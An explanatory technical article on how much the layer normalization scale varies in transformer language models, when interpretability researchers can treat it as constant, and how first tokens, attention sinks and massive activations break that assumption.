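# How much the layer normalization scale varies between prompts and positions, and when it can be treated as constant

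## What the normalization scale is and what freezing it means

Layer normalization is a step in transformer language models such as GPT and Claude. It divides a token's internal vector by a number computed from that vector before the next part of the network uses it. Engineers include the step because it keeps training stable. But it complicates the work of researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to identify which internal parts of a network produce a given output, so many of them replace the computed number with a fixed one. Whether they can safely do this depends on how much the number varies and what causes the variation.

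A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. It first turns each token into a vector of fixed length d, then passes the vectors through a stack of blocks, each with two sublayers. The attention layer brings in information from earlier positions through several attention heads working in parallel, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this architecture in terms of a residual stream, a running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds its output to. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last block, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into one score (a logit)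 for each token in the vocabulary, and a final function turns the logits into probabilities.

In GPT-2, the 2019 family of OpenAI models used in most of this research, each attention layer and each MLP normalizes its own copy of the residual stream before using it, while the stream itself stays unnormalized. The model normalizes once more before the unembedding. GPT-2 Small has twelve blocks and therefore 25 normalization steps, each of which computes a new scale for every token.

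### The formulas, and what folds away

For a stream vector x with d entries, LayerNorm (LN) computes

μ = (1/d) Σ xᵢ

σ = √( (1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)² + ε )

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

Here ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The gain γ and the bias β are vectors that the model learns in training and then applies identically to every token. The normalization scale is σ. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, leaves out the centring and usually the bias:

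RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/σ, with σ = √( (1/d) Σ xᵢ² + ε )

*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) describes LayerNorm's standardization as three steps: centre x by removing the part that points along the all-ones vector, scale what remains to length 1, and multiply by √d. Ignoring ε, σ equals the length of the centred vector divided by √d, so σ varies in proportion to that length. If d = 1,024, for example, √d is 32, and a centred vector of length 500 has a σ of about 15.6. Dividing by σ gives it length 32, as it would for a centred vector of length 50 or 5,000.

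Centring seems to matter little. Gupta and colleagues passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured the angle between the stream and the all-ones vector. In every model except GPT-2 XL, the two were on average at right angles before any normalization, so centring had almost nothing to remove.

Everything in LayerNorm except the division can move into the neighbouring weights. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation: it multiplies x by the fixed matrix P = I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where 1 is the all-ones vector. Suppose the layer that reads the normalized vector applies a weight matrix W and a bias b. Then

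W·LN(x) + b = (1/σ) · (W diag(γ) P) x + (Wβ + b)

Both brackets contain only numbers fixed by training, so a researcher can multiply them out once and use the results as new weights. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), a study of a single attention head in GPT-2 Small, used a model rewritten this way. The rewritten model has the same output probabilities as the original, but its normalization layers only divide by the scale. This division is the only nonlinear part of the normalization. Elhage and colleagues point out that batch normalization, an older method, uses a fixed mean and variance once training is over, so the whole operation, including the division, can be folded into the weights.

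### Why one division causes so much trouble

Circuit analysis tries to explain a behaviour by tracing it to particular components (heads, MLPs, or smaller units) and the connections between them. The residual stream seems well suited to this because its final vector is a sum, r = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one term for each component. If the logits were a fixed linear function of r, each logit would be the sum of separate contributions from the components.

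With the division in place, component i contributes its linear share divided by σ(r). For centred vectors, and again ignoring ε,

d·σ² = |r|² = Σ |cᵢ|² + 2 Σ cᵢ·cⱼ (the second sum running over pairs)

so the share depends on the size of every other component and on how they all line up. Removing a component takes away its own term and also changes the divisor for everything that remains.

The effect of removing a component on the divisor depends on the component's direction. For example, removing a component of length 100 from the earlier vector of length 500 leaves a length of about 490 if the component is at right angles to the rest of the stream, so σ falls by 2%, from 15.6 to 15.3. If the component points the same way as the rest, the remaining length is 400, σ falls to 12.5, and the contribution of every other component grows by a quarter.

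This also happens at the normalizations before the final one. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) notes that each component affects almost every later one through the scale. A head in the second block changes the divisor for the layers after it, including layers whose weights don't read from the direction the head writes in. To account for this, Elhage and colleagues treat the scale as a variable weight on each path through the network, which they say makes paths through different sets of layers harder to compare.

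The model may also be computing something with the division. *Re-Examining LayerNorm* (Winsor, 2022), from the AI safety company Conjecture, showed that small networks with normalization as their only nonlinearity can learn to classify handwritten digits, separate two interleaved spirals, and nearly separate the two classes on a sphere cut into eight alternating parts. Fixing σ at a single number would reduce these networks to linear classifiers, because stacked linear layers collapse into one linear map. Stretching the data in one direction and then normalizing pushes points towards two opposite poles, which approximates taking the sign of a number. Shifting the data and then normalizing folds it over, which approximates an absolute value. These are toy networks, and the spiral one was only three units wide, so they show what the operation can do, but not whether a language model uses it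 that way.

### Two kinds of frozen scale

"Freezing LayerNorm" means replacing σ with a number that stays the same when the vector changes. There are two ways to choose that number, and the literature often uses the same phrase for both.

A constant scale is one number per normalization layer, averaged over many tokens and then used for every token of every prompt. Baroni and colleagues build it into the model as FakeLN, which is LayerNorm with σ replaced by such an average. The resulting model's output differs from the original's at every token whose own σ differs from the average, even without an intervention.

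A cached scale is the value σ took at one token and one layer on an unmodified run. The researcher records this value and holds it fixed while estimating what a component does. This doesn't change the original run, because every vector is still divided by its own σ. It can introduce an error only when the residual stream is altered in a way that would have changed the true σ.

Because a constant scale alters the model's predictions, its cost shows up in the usual measure of a language model, the cross-entropy loss. For each position, take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the natural logarithm, reverse the sign, and average over many tokens:

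L = −(1/N) Σ ln pₜ

Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. Baroni and colleagues measured a loss of 3.10 for the original GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText, a public recreation of its training data. That corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 4.5% on the right token. GPT-2 XL, which has twelve times as many parameters, has a loss of 2.56.

Much of the evidence about constant scales depends on differences in loss of around 0.05, which are modest but real. A rise of 0.05 multiplies the typical probability the model gives the correct next token by about 0.95, taking 4.5% to 4.3%. That rise is a little under a tenth of the gap in loss between GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, estimated from scaling laws that it equals roughly the difference in loss between a model with 117 million parameters and one with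 93 million, and considered it significant by the standards of modern language models.

Further training alone can change the loss by more than this. In Baroni and colleagues' control run, 300 ordinary fine-tuning steps lowered GPT-2 Small's loss on OpenWebText from 3.10 to 3.01, so a model with a constant scale needs to be compared with one that had the same extra training. The loss is also an average, so a rise of 0.05 can come from slightly worse predictions everywhere or from an increase of 50 nats on one token in a thousand.

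### Who freezes which

Heimersheim describes freezing as using an average calculated over a few prompts, and cites three earlier works as examples: Bricken and colleagues' *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), the *Copy Suppression* paper, and Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues' *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). This description doesn't fit at least the last two works.

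McDougall and colleagues froze the scale in an experiment on self-repair, the tendency of later heads to compensate when earlier ones are disturbed. They edited the outputs of certain heads and fed the resulting changes into the queries of later heads (the vectors that determine where a head attends). They used a cached scale, meaning they held the scaling factor at its value from the original forward pass. In a related test, they amplified the signal from one head to the later heads that suppress copying, and found the same upward trend in attention whether or not they froze the normalization. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one kind of intervention on a few heads.

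Kissane and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few interpretable directions, or features. Their recursive method starts from a feature active on a given prompt and splits its activation into contributions from earlier features and components, working back to the input tokens. The split is linear only if attention patterns and LayerNorm scales stay fixed. Because the method splits the activation on that prompt, the fixed scale must again be the one cached from that prompt.

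The circuit methods of 2025 follow the same pattern. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. They hold attention patterns and "normalization denominators" at their values from that prompt and add correction terms for whatever the features fail to reconstruct, so that the simplified model reproduces the original's output exactly. They liken the result to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere. When they perturbed both models, the effects often had similar directions but could differ greatly in size after several layers. They suspect that the missing denominators cause this difference but have not isolated their effect.

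Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain which positions attention heads attend to. If a normalization step comes before the query and key weights, they first apply a linearized version of that step to the feature vectors. Their terms must add up to the attention score on the prompt being studied, and using the scale cached from that prompt, rather than an average, guarantees this.

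Another approach is to normalize each piece separately. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) does this for individual feature contributions and describes it as an approximation, since the real model normalizes their sum. Giving each feature its own scale removes differences in size between features. McDougall and colleagues similarly set each input vector to length √d when they studied an attention head's weights in isolation. That is easier to defend, because in their idealized set-up the single vector was the whole input.

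Truly constant scales appear mostly in experiments by Heimersheim and by Baroni and colleagues, who retrain models to work with them. Baroni and colleagues use constant scales in their LN-free models, but they use the cached scale of the final normalization to test direct logit attribution, a standard estimate of what a component adds to the logits. They find sizeable errors in ordinary GPT-2 Small.

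### The inference under examination

Heimersheim describes the usual reasoning for freezing σ. In earlier measurements, σ did not vary much between forward passes, excluding the first token and the end-of-text tokens that separate documents. This suggests that an average could replace it.

Saying that the scale is "roughly constant" can assume both that one number fits every token and that σ stays the same when a component is changed. Either assumption can hold without the other. Suppose σ is 15.6 at every token of every prompt, but one component supplies most of the stream's length. Treating σ as a constant would introduce no error in the unmodified model, but using the cached σ would badly misstate the effect of removing that component. Now suppose σ ranges from 10 to 40 across tokens, and the length at each token comes from hundreds of small, unrelated contributions. An average σ would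 be a poor approximation, but each token's cached σ would be nearly exact for the removal of any one contribution. Measuring the spread of σ over many prompts tests the first assumption. To test the second, we have to change a component, let the model recompute σ, and measure how far it moves.

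## How much the scale varies at ordinary positions

Anyone who can read a model's internal vectors can test whether one number fits every token by measuring how much σ varies. You can run the model on a few hundred varied prompts, without intervening, and record σ for every token at each normalization layer, which gives 25 values per token for GPT-2 Small. After excluding the first position of each prompt and any end-of-text or padding tokens, you then compute the mean σ̄ and the standard deviation of the remaining values separately for each layer. The standard deviation divided by the mean is the coefficient of variation (CV), which expresses the spread as a percentage of the average.

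The exceptional positions have to be excluded first because a few of them can account for most of the measured variation. If ninety-nine tokens have the same σ and the hundredth has a σ ten times as large, the CV is 82%. Baroni and colleagues leave out position 0 and all end-of-text tokens for a similar reason when they compute the average σ that their fine-tuning pushes GPT-2 towards.

Because σ is the length of the stream vector divided by √d, the two have the same CV, and studies that measure only lengths still count as evidence. (For LayerNorm the relevant length is that of the centred vector, but Gupta and colleagues found that centring removes almost nothing in most models.)

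The variance of σ is the sum of the average variance among tokens within a prompt and the variance of the prompt averages. Suppose the standard deviation of σ is 12% of its mean within a typical prompt, and the standard deviation of the prompt averages is 3%. The overall CV is then √(12² + 3²), or about 12.4%. The average σ hardly changes from prompt to prompt in this example, but comparing only the averages misses the variation within each prompt, so a single constant would not fit every token to within 3%.

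### What a given spread costs

Suppose a layer divides by the constant σ̄ when the true scale is σ. For a centred vector x, and leaving the learned gain and bias aside, the output is

x/σ̄ = (σ/σ̄) · (x/σ)

Dividing a token's vector by the average σ instead of its own σ changes the vector's length but not its direction. If the token's σ is 10% above average, the vector comes out 10% too long. These errors can multiply in an attention layer, because an attention score is the dot product of one token's query and another's key. If both tokens have a σ 10% above average, their score comes out 21% too large (ignoring bias terms).

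The cost over many tokens depends on which constant the researcher picks, so it makes sense to ask about the best one. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, derive it by least squares, for a method that phases normalization out during training. Without the gain, the task is to choose the multiplier c that makes the following error as small as possible on average:

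|x/σ − c·x|² = d · (1 − cσ)²

The two sides are equal because |x| = σ√d. Write E[…] for an average over tokens. The best multiplier is c = E[σ]/E[σ²], and substituting it back leaves an average error of

d · (1 − E[σ]²/E[σ²]) = d · CV²/(1 + CV²)

where the last step uses E[σ²] = σ̄²(1 + CV²). Every correctly normalized vector has a squared length of d. So CV²/(1 + CV²) is the share of the normalized signal's energy, meaning its squared length, that the constant fails to reproduce.

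Dividing by the best constant leaves an error of about 1% of the energy when the CV is 10%, about 8% when it is 30%, and 20% when it is 50%. The best constant is σ̄(1 + CV²), slightly larger than the average σ̄. Dividing by σ̄ instead is almost as good when the spread is small. The error is then CV², which is 1% at a CV of 10% and 9% at a CV of 30%.

This formula covers one layer that receives its usual input. If every layer uses a constant, errors in the early layers change the vectors that reach the later ones. Heimersheim found that freezing all of GPT-2 Small's layers at once, without retraining, broke the model. So a loss of 1% per layer doesn't guarantee a small loss overall.

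Work on faster hardware gives some evidence of how much error in σ a model tolerates. In *HAAN*, Peng, Qin and colleagues (2025) estimated each token's σ in LLaMA-7B from only the first 256 of the vector's 4,096 entries. Accuracy on five multiple-choice tests barely changed, although the same runs also used low-precision inputs and extrapolated some scales from earlier layers. With 128 entries, accuracy fell from 70% to 57% on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution where guessing gives 50%. If the entries were independent draws from a normal distribution, estimates from 256 and 128 entries would typically miss the true σ by about 4% and 6%. Real entries vary in size much more than such draws would, so the actual errors were probably larger.

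### Growth with depth

Heimersheim wrote in 2024 that σ does not vary a lot between forward passes, based on plots from 2023. For those plots, Heimersheim and a colleague asked GPT-4 to write dozens of passages that could have come from GPT-2's training data, and added a few of their own. They ran GPT-2 XL on the passages and recorded the length of the residual stream vector at every layer and position except position 0. They plotted a histogram of the lengths at each layer and compared average lengths across a range of open models.

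This work is the usual citation for small variation between prompts, but it gives no CV or other measure of the spread. Neither does Heimersheim's 2024 paper, which computes its constants from 16 prompts. Baroni and colleagues plot lengths at later positions for each layer of GPT-2 Medium, but they also give no CV. The assumption that the scale varies little motivated the experiments on constant scales, yet for the models used in most of them, no number for that variation has been published.

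The 2023 plots show that σ grows with depth. Between blocks 5 and 41 of GPT-2 XL's 48, the length rose by about 4.5% per block, which compounds to a factor of about 4.9. Each normalization layer therefore needs its own constant. Even if every token had the same σ at any given depth, σ would vary across these blocks with a CV of about 45%, and using a single constant for all of them would lose about 17% of the energy.

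In most of the other models, the stream's length also grew exponentially over long stretches. In GPT-2 Small and DistilGPT-2, a compressed version of it, the length grew faster than exponentially. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, it fell across part of the network. The fall surprised Heimersheim and his colleague, because each layer reads only a normalized copy of the stream, which carries no direct information about the stream's size, so a layer should have trouble writing a vector of the right size to cancel an earlier one. They suggested that cancelling might still work in a model whose σ is predictable enough for the weights to account for it.

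The growth seems to come from the weights rather than the text. When researchers fed random vectors, all normalized to the same size, into GPT-2 XL's MLPs, the outputs grew from block 30 to block 43 about as fast as in real runs. Their favoured explanation was that normalization makes old information hard to delete but easy to outweigh, since a layer only has to write slightly larger vectors than earlier layers did. If the growth does come from the weights, the average σ at each depth should be much the same for any ordinary text.

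The same measurements are relevant to the second assumption, that σ stays constant when a component changes. A layer's output must be 30% as long as the stream to lengthen it by 4.5% if the two are at right angles, but only 4.5% as long if they point the same way. The attention and MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL were much too short to produce the observed growth at right angles, so they must partly align with the stream. This alignment makes σ more sensitive to their removal.

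Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern in LLaMA-7B. They plotted 1/σ on a logarithmic scale for a handful of random tokens across 64 normalization layers. It dropped steeply at first and then followed a nearly straight line, so σ was growing by a roughly constant percentage per layer. They used this pattern to avoid computing σ at every layer. Within a chosen run of layers, the hardware computes σ once per token, at the start, and extrapolates the rest using the same growth rate for all tokens. They fitted this rate on 100 samples of Wikipedia text.

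Extrapolating across normalization layers 50 to 60 left WinoGrande accuracy at 70%. Across layers 30 to 40 it fell to 62%, and across layers 10 to 20 it fell to 50%, the level of guessing. In GPT-2 XL and Meta's OPT-2.7B, extrapolating across late layers changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. These results support the claim that tokens share a growth rate in the late layers, while each token keeps its own starting level. This is a weaker claim than a constant scale, because the method could work perfectly for two tokens whose scales differ by half.

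Differences in scale between layers also complicate activation steering, in which researchers add a vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that the stream's length varies so much with depth and between model families that an added vector of fixed length would be negligible in some layers or models and overwhelming in others. Its method therefore sets the added vector's length to a fraction of the length of each token's stream.

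### Measured spread in newer models

Most published CVs also come from steering research, because some steering methods treat the stream's length at a given layer as fixed. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) give the most detailed figures in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. They measured stream lengths in seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on ten collections of text, including web pages, news, fiction, scientific papers, code and medical questions. All of these models use RMSNorm, so the CV of the stream's length is also the CV of the σ that the next normalization layer computes.

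The table gives their averages over the ten collections, measured three-quarters of the way through each network. One pair of columns covers the last token of each prompt, and the other covers tokens the model generated. "Energy lost" is CV²/(1 + CV²), computed from each average.

| Model | CV, last prompt token | Energy lost | CV, generated tokens | Energy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 0.4% | 15.4% | 2.3% |
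| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 0.6% | 12.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 0.8% | 15.7% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 0.6% | 13.7% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 0.5% | 11.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 0.8% | 89.6% | 44.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 21.7% | 21.1% | 4.3% |

For the Llama and Qwen models, the last-token figures support the usual claim. The CV was between 4.5% and 14.6% for every model and collection of text, and even a CV of 14.6% reduces the energy by only about 2%.

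There are two reasons to think these figures understate the variation a constant scale would have to cover. First, Aparin and Gaintseva computed the CV separately for each collection and then averaged, which leaves out any difference in typical length between collections, such as code and news, that the same constant would have to cover. Second, the last token of a prompt may be unrepresentative. Most questions end in a question mark, so the measurements for a set of questions mostly come from the same token. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the CV was about 6% on two sets of general questions and about 13% on news articles and web pages, which fits this explanation. The CVs for scientific papers and code, 6.7% and 5.8%, fit it less well.

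The generated tokens are a better match for "every ordinary token" because they cover many positions and kinds of word but exclude the start of the prompt. In the five instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models (further trained to follow requests), the CV for these tokens was 11% to 16%, up to two and a half times the last-token figure. The energy lost is still only 1% to 2.4%. The CV across all prompt tokens is much higher, at 100% to 479%, but the first few positions inflate it.

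The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has no instruction training, had an ordinary last-token CV but a CV of nearly 90% over its generated tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva observe that the model is less stable when it generates without constraint, particularly in the later layers. A base model that runs past the natural end of a document may produce special tokens and start a new document, and a few extreme tokens of that kind could account for the high CV. This is only a guess, which the averages can't confirm.

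Gemma-2-9B is a clearer exception. Its last-token CV ranged from 17% on medical questions to 88% on scientific papers, so using a constant would lose between 3% and 44% of the energy. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect the cause is Gemma 2's architecture, which normalizes each layer's output as well as its input. This may be part of the explanation, but it's hard to reconcile with the measurements of a smaller model of the same design in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*.

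*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) gives a CV for every layer of eight models, measured at the last token of 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In the later layers, the CV was at most 8.5% in the paper's four main models and at most 14.6% across all eight, including Gemma-2-2B. On questions from the same test, Aparin and Gaintseva found 51% for Gemma-2-9B. The comparison isn't exact, because the two models differ in size and training and the prompts end differently. But if the extra normalization were the whole cause, Gemma-2-2B should show more of the effect than it does. Gemma-2-2B and GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model from 2025, did have more spread in some layers than the other six.

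Within a model, the scale tends to vary less in later layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same paper found CVs of 7.2% to 13.4% in the earlier group of layers and 1.7% to 8.0% in the later group. Aparin and Gaintseva likewise found the lowest CV after the last block in all seven models. In these tests, a constant would therefore fit the final normalization better than earlier ones.

The scale seems to behave differently in vision and speech models. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted the inputs of LayerNorm layers against their outputs in an image classifier, a speech model and an image generator. Each token's entries fall on a straight line with slope 1/σ, so if the scale were constant, the lines for all tokens would be parallel. They were nearly parallel in the early layers. In deeper layers the slopes varied more, and the lines together formed an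 S-shaped curve in which tokens with large entries had the flattest slopes.

Zhu and colleagues estimated that about 99% of the points lay in the straight central part of the curve. Each point is a single entry, and a token has hundreds of them, so this estimate doesn't imply that a constant fits 99% of tokens. Most entries are close to zero, where lines of any slope nearly meet, so σ could still vary widely. The plots also include every token, so a few exceptional ones may be responsible for much of the curve.

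Position has little effect on the scale after the first few tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the CV across texts stayed fairly steady over later prompt positions, and in most of the instruction-tuned models the average length of generated tokens was nearly the same across positions. None of the studies above breaks the spread down by word frequency or token type, so they cannot show whether σ is systematically higher for, say, rare names than for common words.

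Aparin and Gaintseva trained simple classifiers to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from vectors in the residual stream. Classifiers given only a vector's direction did about as well as those given the whole vector, while those given only its length performed close to chance. This was true even for Gemma, where lengths vary widely. An analyst who treats the scale as constant is therefore unlikely to miss these concepts, but the result doesn't cover other things that length might track, such as the model's confidence in its next word.

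### Why the spread is small

High dimensionality is a standard reason to expect a small spread. The squared length of a vector is the sum of its d squared entries, and if the entries vary independently, the fluctuations mostly cancel. For independent, normally distributed entries with mean zero and equal variance, the CV of the length is about 1/√(2d). This effect is called thin-shell concentration because the vectors all lie close to the surface of one sphere. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) invokes it and reports that the measured CV at each layer is small and shrinks with width at the predicted rate.

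The Llama figures fit this account poorly. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries per vector, for which the formula gives a CV of 1.1%, but Aparin and Gaintseva measured 8%, about what 80 independent entries would produce. The CV also rose with width in their three instruction-tuned Llama models, from 6.0% at 2,048 entries to 8.0% at 4,096 and 8.8% at 8,192, whereas the theory predicts it would halve between the first and the last. These models also differ in other ways, so the three of them are weak grounds for rejecting a scaling law. But the entries of a real stream clearly don't vary independently, and a width in the thousands isn't enough by itself to justify treating the scale as constant.

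A second mechanism could keep σ steady. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* notes that a few entries of the stream, called "massive activations", are far larger than the rest and stay roughly constant across inputs. If these entries supply 90% of the squared length, and the squared length of the remainder varies by 40% from token to token, then the total squared length varies by only 4% and σ by about 2%. But an experiment that removed these entries would cut σ by about two-thirds.

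## Positions where the scale is far from average

The CVs for ordinary positions exclude the first token of each prompt, end-of-text tokens and padding, because σ there can be several times larger than elsewhere in the same text. Baroni and colleagues measured the length of the residual stream in GPT-2 Medium on 1,000 sequences from the Pile, a large public collection of text. At the first position, an attention head in layer 3 raised the length from about 500 to 3,600. First-token lengths in such models are typically close to ten times those at other positions. The first-token length jumps at layer 2 in GPT-2 Small and between layers 7 and 13 in GPT-2 XL. In the last few layers, it falls back towards its original value.

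Researchers have looked less closely at end-of-text tokens and padding. Baroni and colleagues report consistently higher variance at end-of-text tokens in GPT-2 models but don't give its size. In the 2023 plots by Heimersheim and a colleague, padding positions departed from the steady growth at ordinary positions much as the first position did.

### Why the first token behaves differently

In a GPT-style model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. Its vector at every layer therefore depends only on the token and its position. If every prompt begins with the same start token, σ at position 0 is the same in every prompt.

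Heimersheim and his colleague suggested that the vector's length can fall again because the vector is the same for every prompt, so the weights can encode in advance how large a layer's output must be to cancel earlier content. They applied the same argument to padding, which they assumed was equally cut off from the text.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced both the rise and the fall in Llama and Qwen models. Because the first token attends only to itself, each attention layer multiplies its vector by a fixed matrix. This turns almost any first token towards a particular direction s, which an early MLP strongly amplifies. The MLP multiplies two projections of its input together, and for a few output entries both projections pick out nearly the same direction. Each of those entries is then roughly

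λ (s·h)²

where h is the normalized input, s has length 1, and λ is a large number fixed by training. Since h has length √d, (s·h)² equals d·cos²θ, where θ is the angle between h and s. In Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 entries per vector, a random direction gives an average of 1, while a vector at 60° to s gives 1,024. A moderate turn towards s is enough to produce an enormous output.

In each of seven models, between 98.4% and 99.9% of vocabulary items produced such a spike when placed at position 0. Most of the exceptions were rare characters. Near the end of the network, one or a few layers write similar values with the opposite sign and bring the vector back to an ordinary length, as Heimersheim and his colleague had proposed. In Llama 3 8B this happens only in the last MLP, so the large scale affects nearly every normalization layer except the final one.

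### What an average hides

Suppose a sequence has 1,024 tokens, and σ is 1 at every token except the first, where it is 7.2 (the ratio of 3,600 to 500). The mean is 1 + 6.2/1,024, or about 1.006, so the exceptional token moves it by only 0.6%. The standard deviation is

6.2 × √(1/1,024 × 1,023/1,024) ≈ 0.194

and the CV rises from 0 to about 19%. Someone who saw only the CV might imagine a moderate spread across all the tokens. In fact, dividing by the average gives 1,023 of the vectors almost exactly the right length and makes the first one about seven times too long.

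An error at the first token can matter even if it affects only one token in a thousand, because later tokens attend heavily to the first one. The attention weights in a head must add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of this weight regardless of the token's meaning, and it is usually the first token. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the first token attracted at least 30% of the attention in 55% of heads.

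If a constant scale makes the first token's vector seven times too long, its keys and values are also seven times too long, ignoring bias terms. Later tokens' attention scores for the first token are then seven times too large in magnitude, and so is what it adds to their attention outputs per unit of attention. The error can therefore spread through the whole sequence.

### How the large norm produces a sink

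Normalization removes a vector's length before the model computes keys, so a long vector doesn't attract attention just by being long. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains the attention by the effect of a few huge entries on the divisor σ. These entries almost entirely determine σ, and dividing by it pushes all the other entries close to zero. Any token with these huge entries therefore ends up with nearly the same sparse vector, so its key hardly changes between prompts and the model can learn to make other tokens' queries match it. In LLaMA2-7B, the huge entries appear in the output of layer 2, and from layer 3 onwards most attention goes to the tokens that have them.

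A sink usually adds little to the tokens that attend to it, because its value vector is short. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) gives an example from a model that controls robots using images and language. In one layer, the start token received 78% of the attention, but its value vector had a length of 0.73, compared with medians of 12.5 for image tokens and 6.2 for language tokens. The same token's largest entry in the residual stream was 1,049 to 3,784 times the median, depending on the layer.

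Models can also form sinks without the large norm. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that normalizing each layer's output as well as its input cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. The proportion of sinks fell only from 46% to 45%, and the model predicted text slightly better. Many sinks also remain in the LN-free GPT-2 models, although the first token's norm is ordinary.

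### Beyond the first token

Sun, Chen and colleagues call an entry a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median entry. They found massive activations in many open models, but not always in the same places. The table gives three of their examples.

| Model | Tokens with massive activations | Largest entry | Median entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B | First token only | 1,264 | 0.4 |
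| LLaMA2-7B | First token; first full stop or newline | 2,622 | 0.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | First token; delimiters; some words such as "and" and "of" | 7,100 | 0.3 |

GPT-2 belongs with LLaMA2-13B, while Mistral-7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 and LLaMA2-70B resemble Mixtral.

These entries produce very large scales. The two massive activations in LLaMA2-13B are 1,264 and 781, with a combined length of 1,486. Dividing by √5,120 gives a σ of about 21. If an ordinary token's entries were normally distributed with a median size of 0.4, its σ would be about 0.6, roughly 1/35 as large. Real entries include more large values than a normal distribution would, so the true ratio is probably smaller. One token with 35 times the usual scale in a sequence of 1,024 would raise the CV to about 103%, which would help explain the CVs of 100% to 479% that Aparin and Gaintseva found across all prompt tokens.

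Full stops and newlines seem to become exceptional for much the same reason as first tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in early layers these tokens attend mostly to themselves, whatever comes before them, so the attention layers turn them towards the same direction s. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) reports evidence that direction matters. Rotating two such tokens' vectors away from the start token's direction removed their massive activations and sinks, and rotating an ordinary token's vector towards it created both.

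The position of massive activations can also depend on whether the prompt has a start token. According to *House of Cards* (2024), Mistral-7B develops them at the first full stop when there is no start token. Adding a start token at the beginning moves them to position 0, while inserting it after the full stop produces them at both places. For the same model and text, excluding position 0 therefore removes them all only when the start token comes first.

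Some tokens develop unusually large norms only partway through the network. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, ran DeepSeek-14B, a distilled reasoning model, on competition mathematics problems. Tokens 0, 1 and 2 had large norms from early on, and tokens 1 and 2 were part of the chat template. Tokens 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 looked ordinary until layer 22, where an MLP turned them into attention sinks with norms at least ten times the average.

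Wong and colleagues found these secondary sinks in several generations of Qwen models, but not in Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or CodeLlama. They lasted between 2 and 22 layers, could occur anywhere in the text, and usually fell on tokens with little meaning. They were weak or absent in small base models and more common after extensive training on mathematics.

Three tokens with ten times the usual scale in a sequence of 10,000 would raise the CV from 0 to about 16%. At a hundred times the usual scale, they would raise it to about 166%. Such tokens must have been rare in the generated text that Aparin and Gaintseva measured. They found a CV of 11% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so at most about one token in 6,700 could have had ten times the usual scale. But they measured at only one depth and did not include long mathematical reasoning.

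### Steady from prompt to prompt, but fragile

A position's scale can be far from average and still vary little between prompts. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that, across 100 sequences, the standard deviation of the largest activation was only 1.1% of its mean in LLaMA2-13B and 5.5% in LLaMA2-7B. Replacing the massive activations with their averages barely changed either model's predictions. One constant can therefore approximate the first token's scale well, as long as it differs from the constant for ordinary tokens. Heimersheim's fine-tuning experiments use separate constants for this reason.

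The same tokens are close to a worst case for the assumption that σ stays constant when a component changes. In LLaMA2-13B, two entries supply nearly all of the length of the first token's vector, and most of their size comes from one early layer. Removing that layer's output would shrink the true σ sharply, but a cached scale would not change. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set just four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests fell from 69% to 37%.

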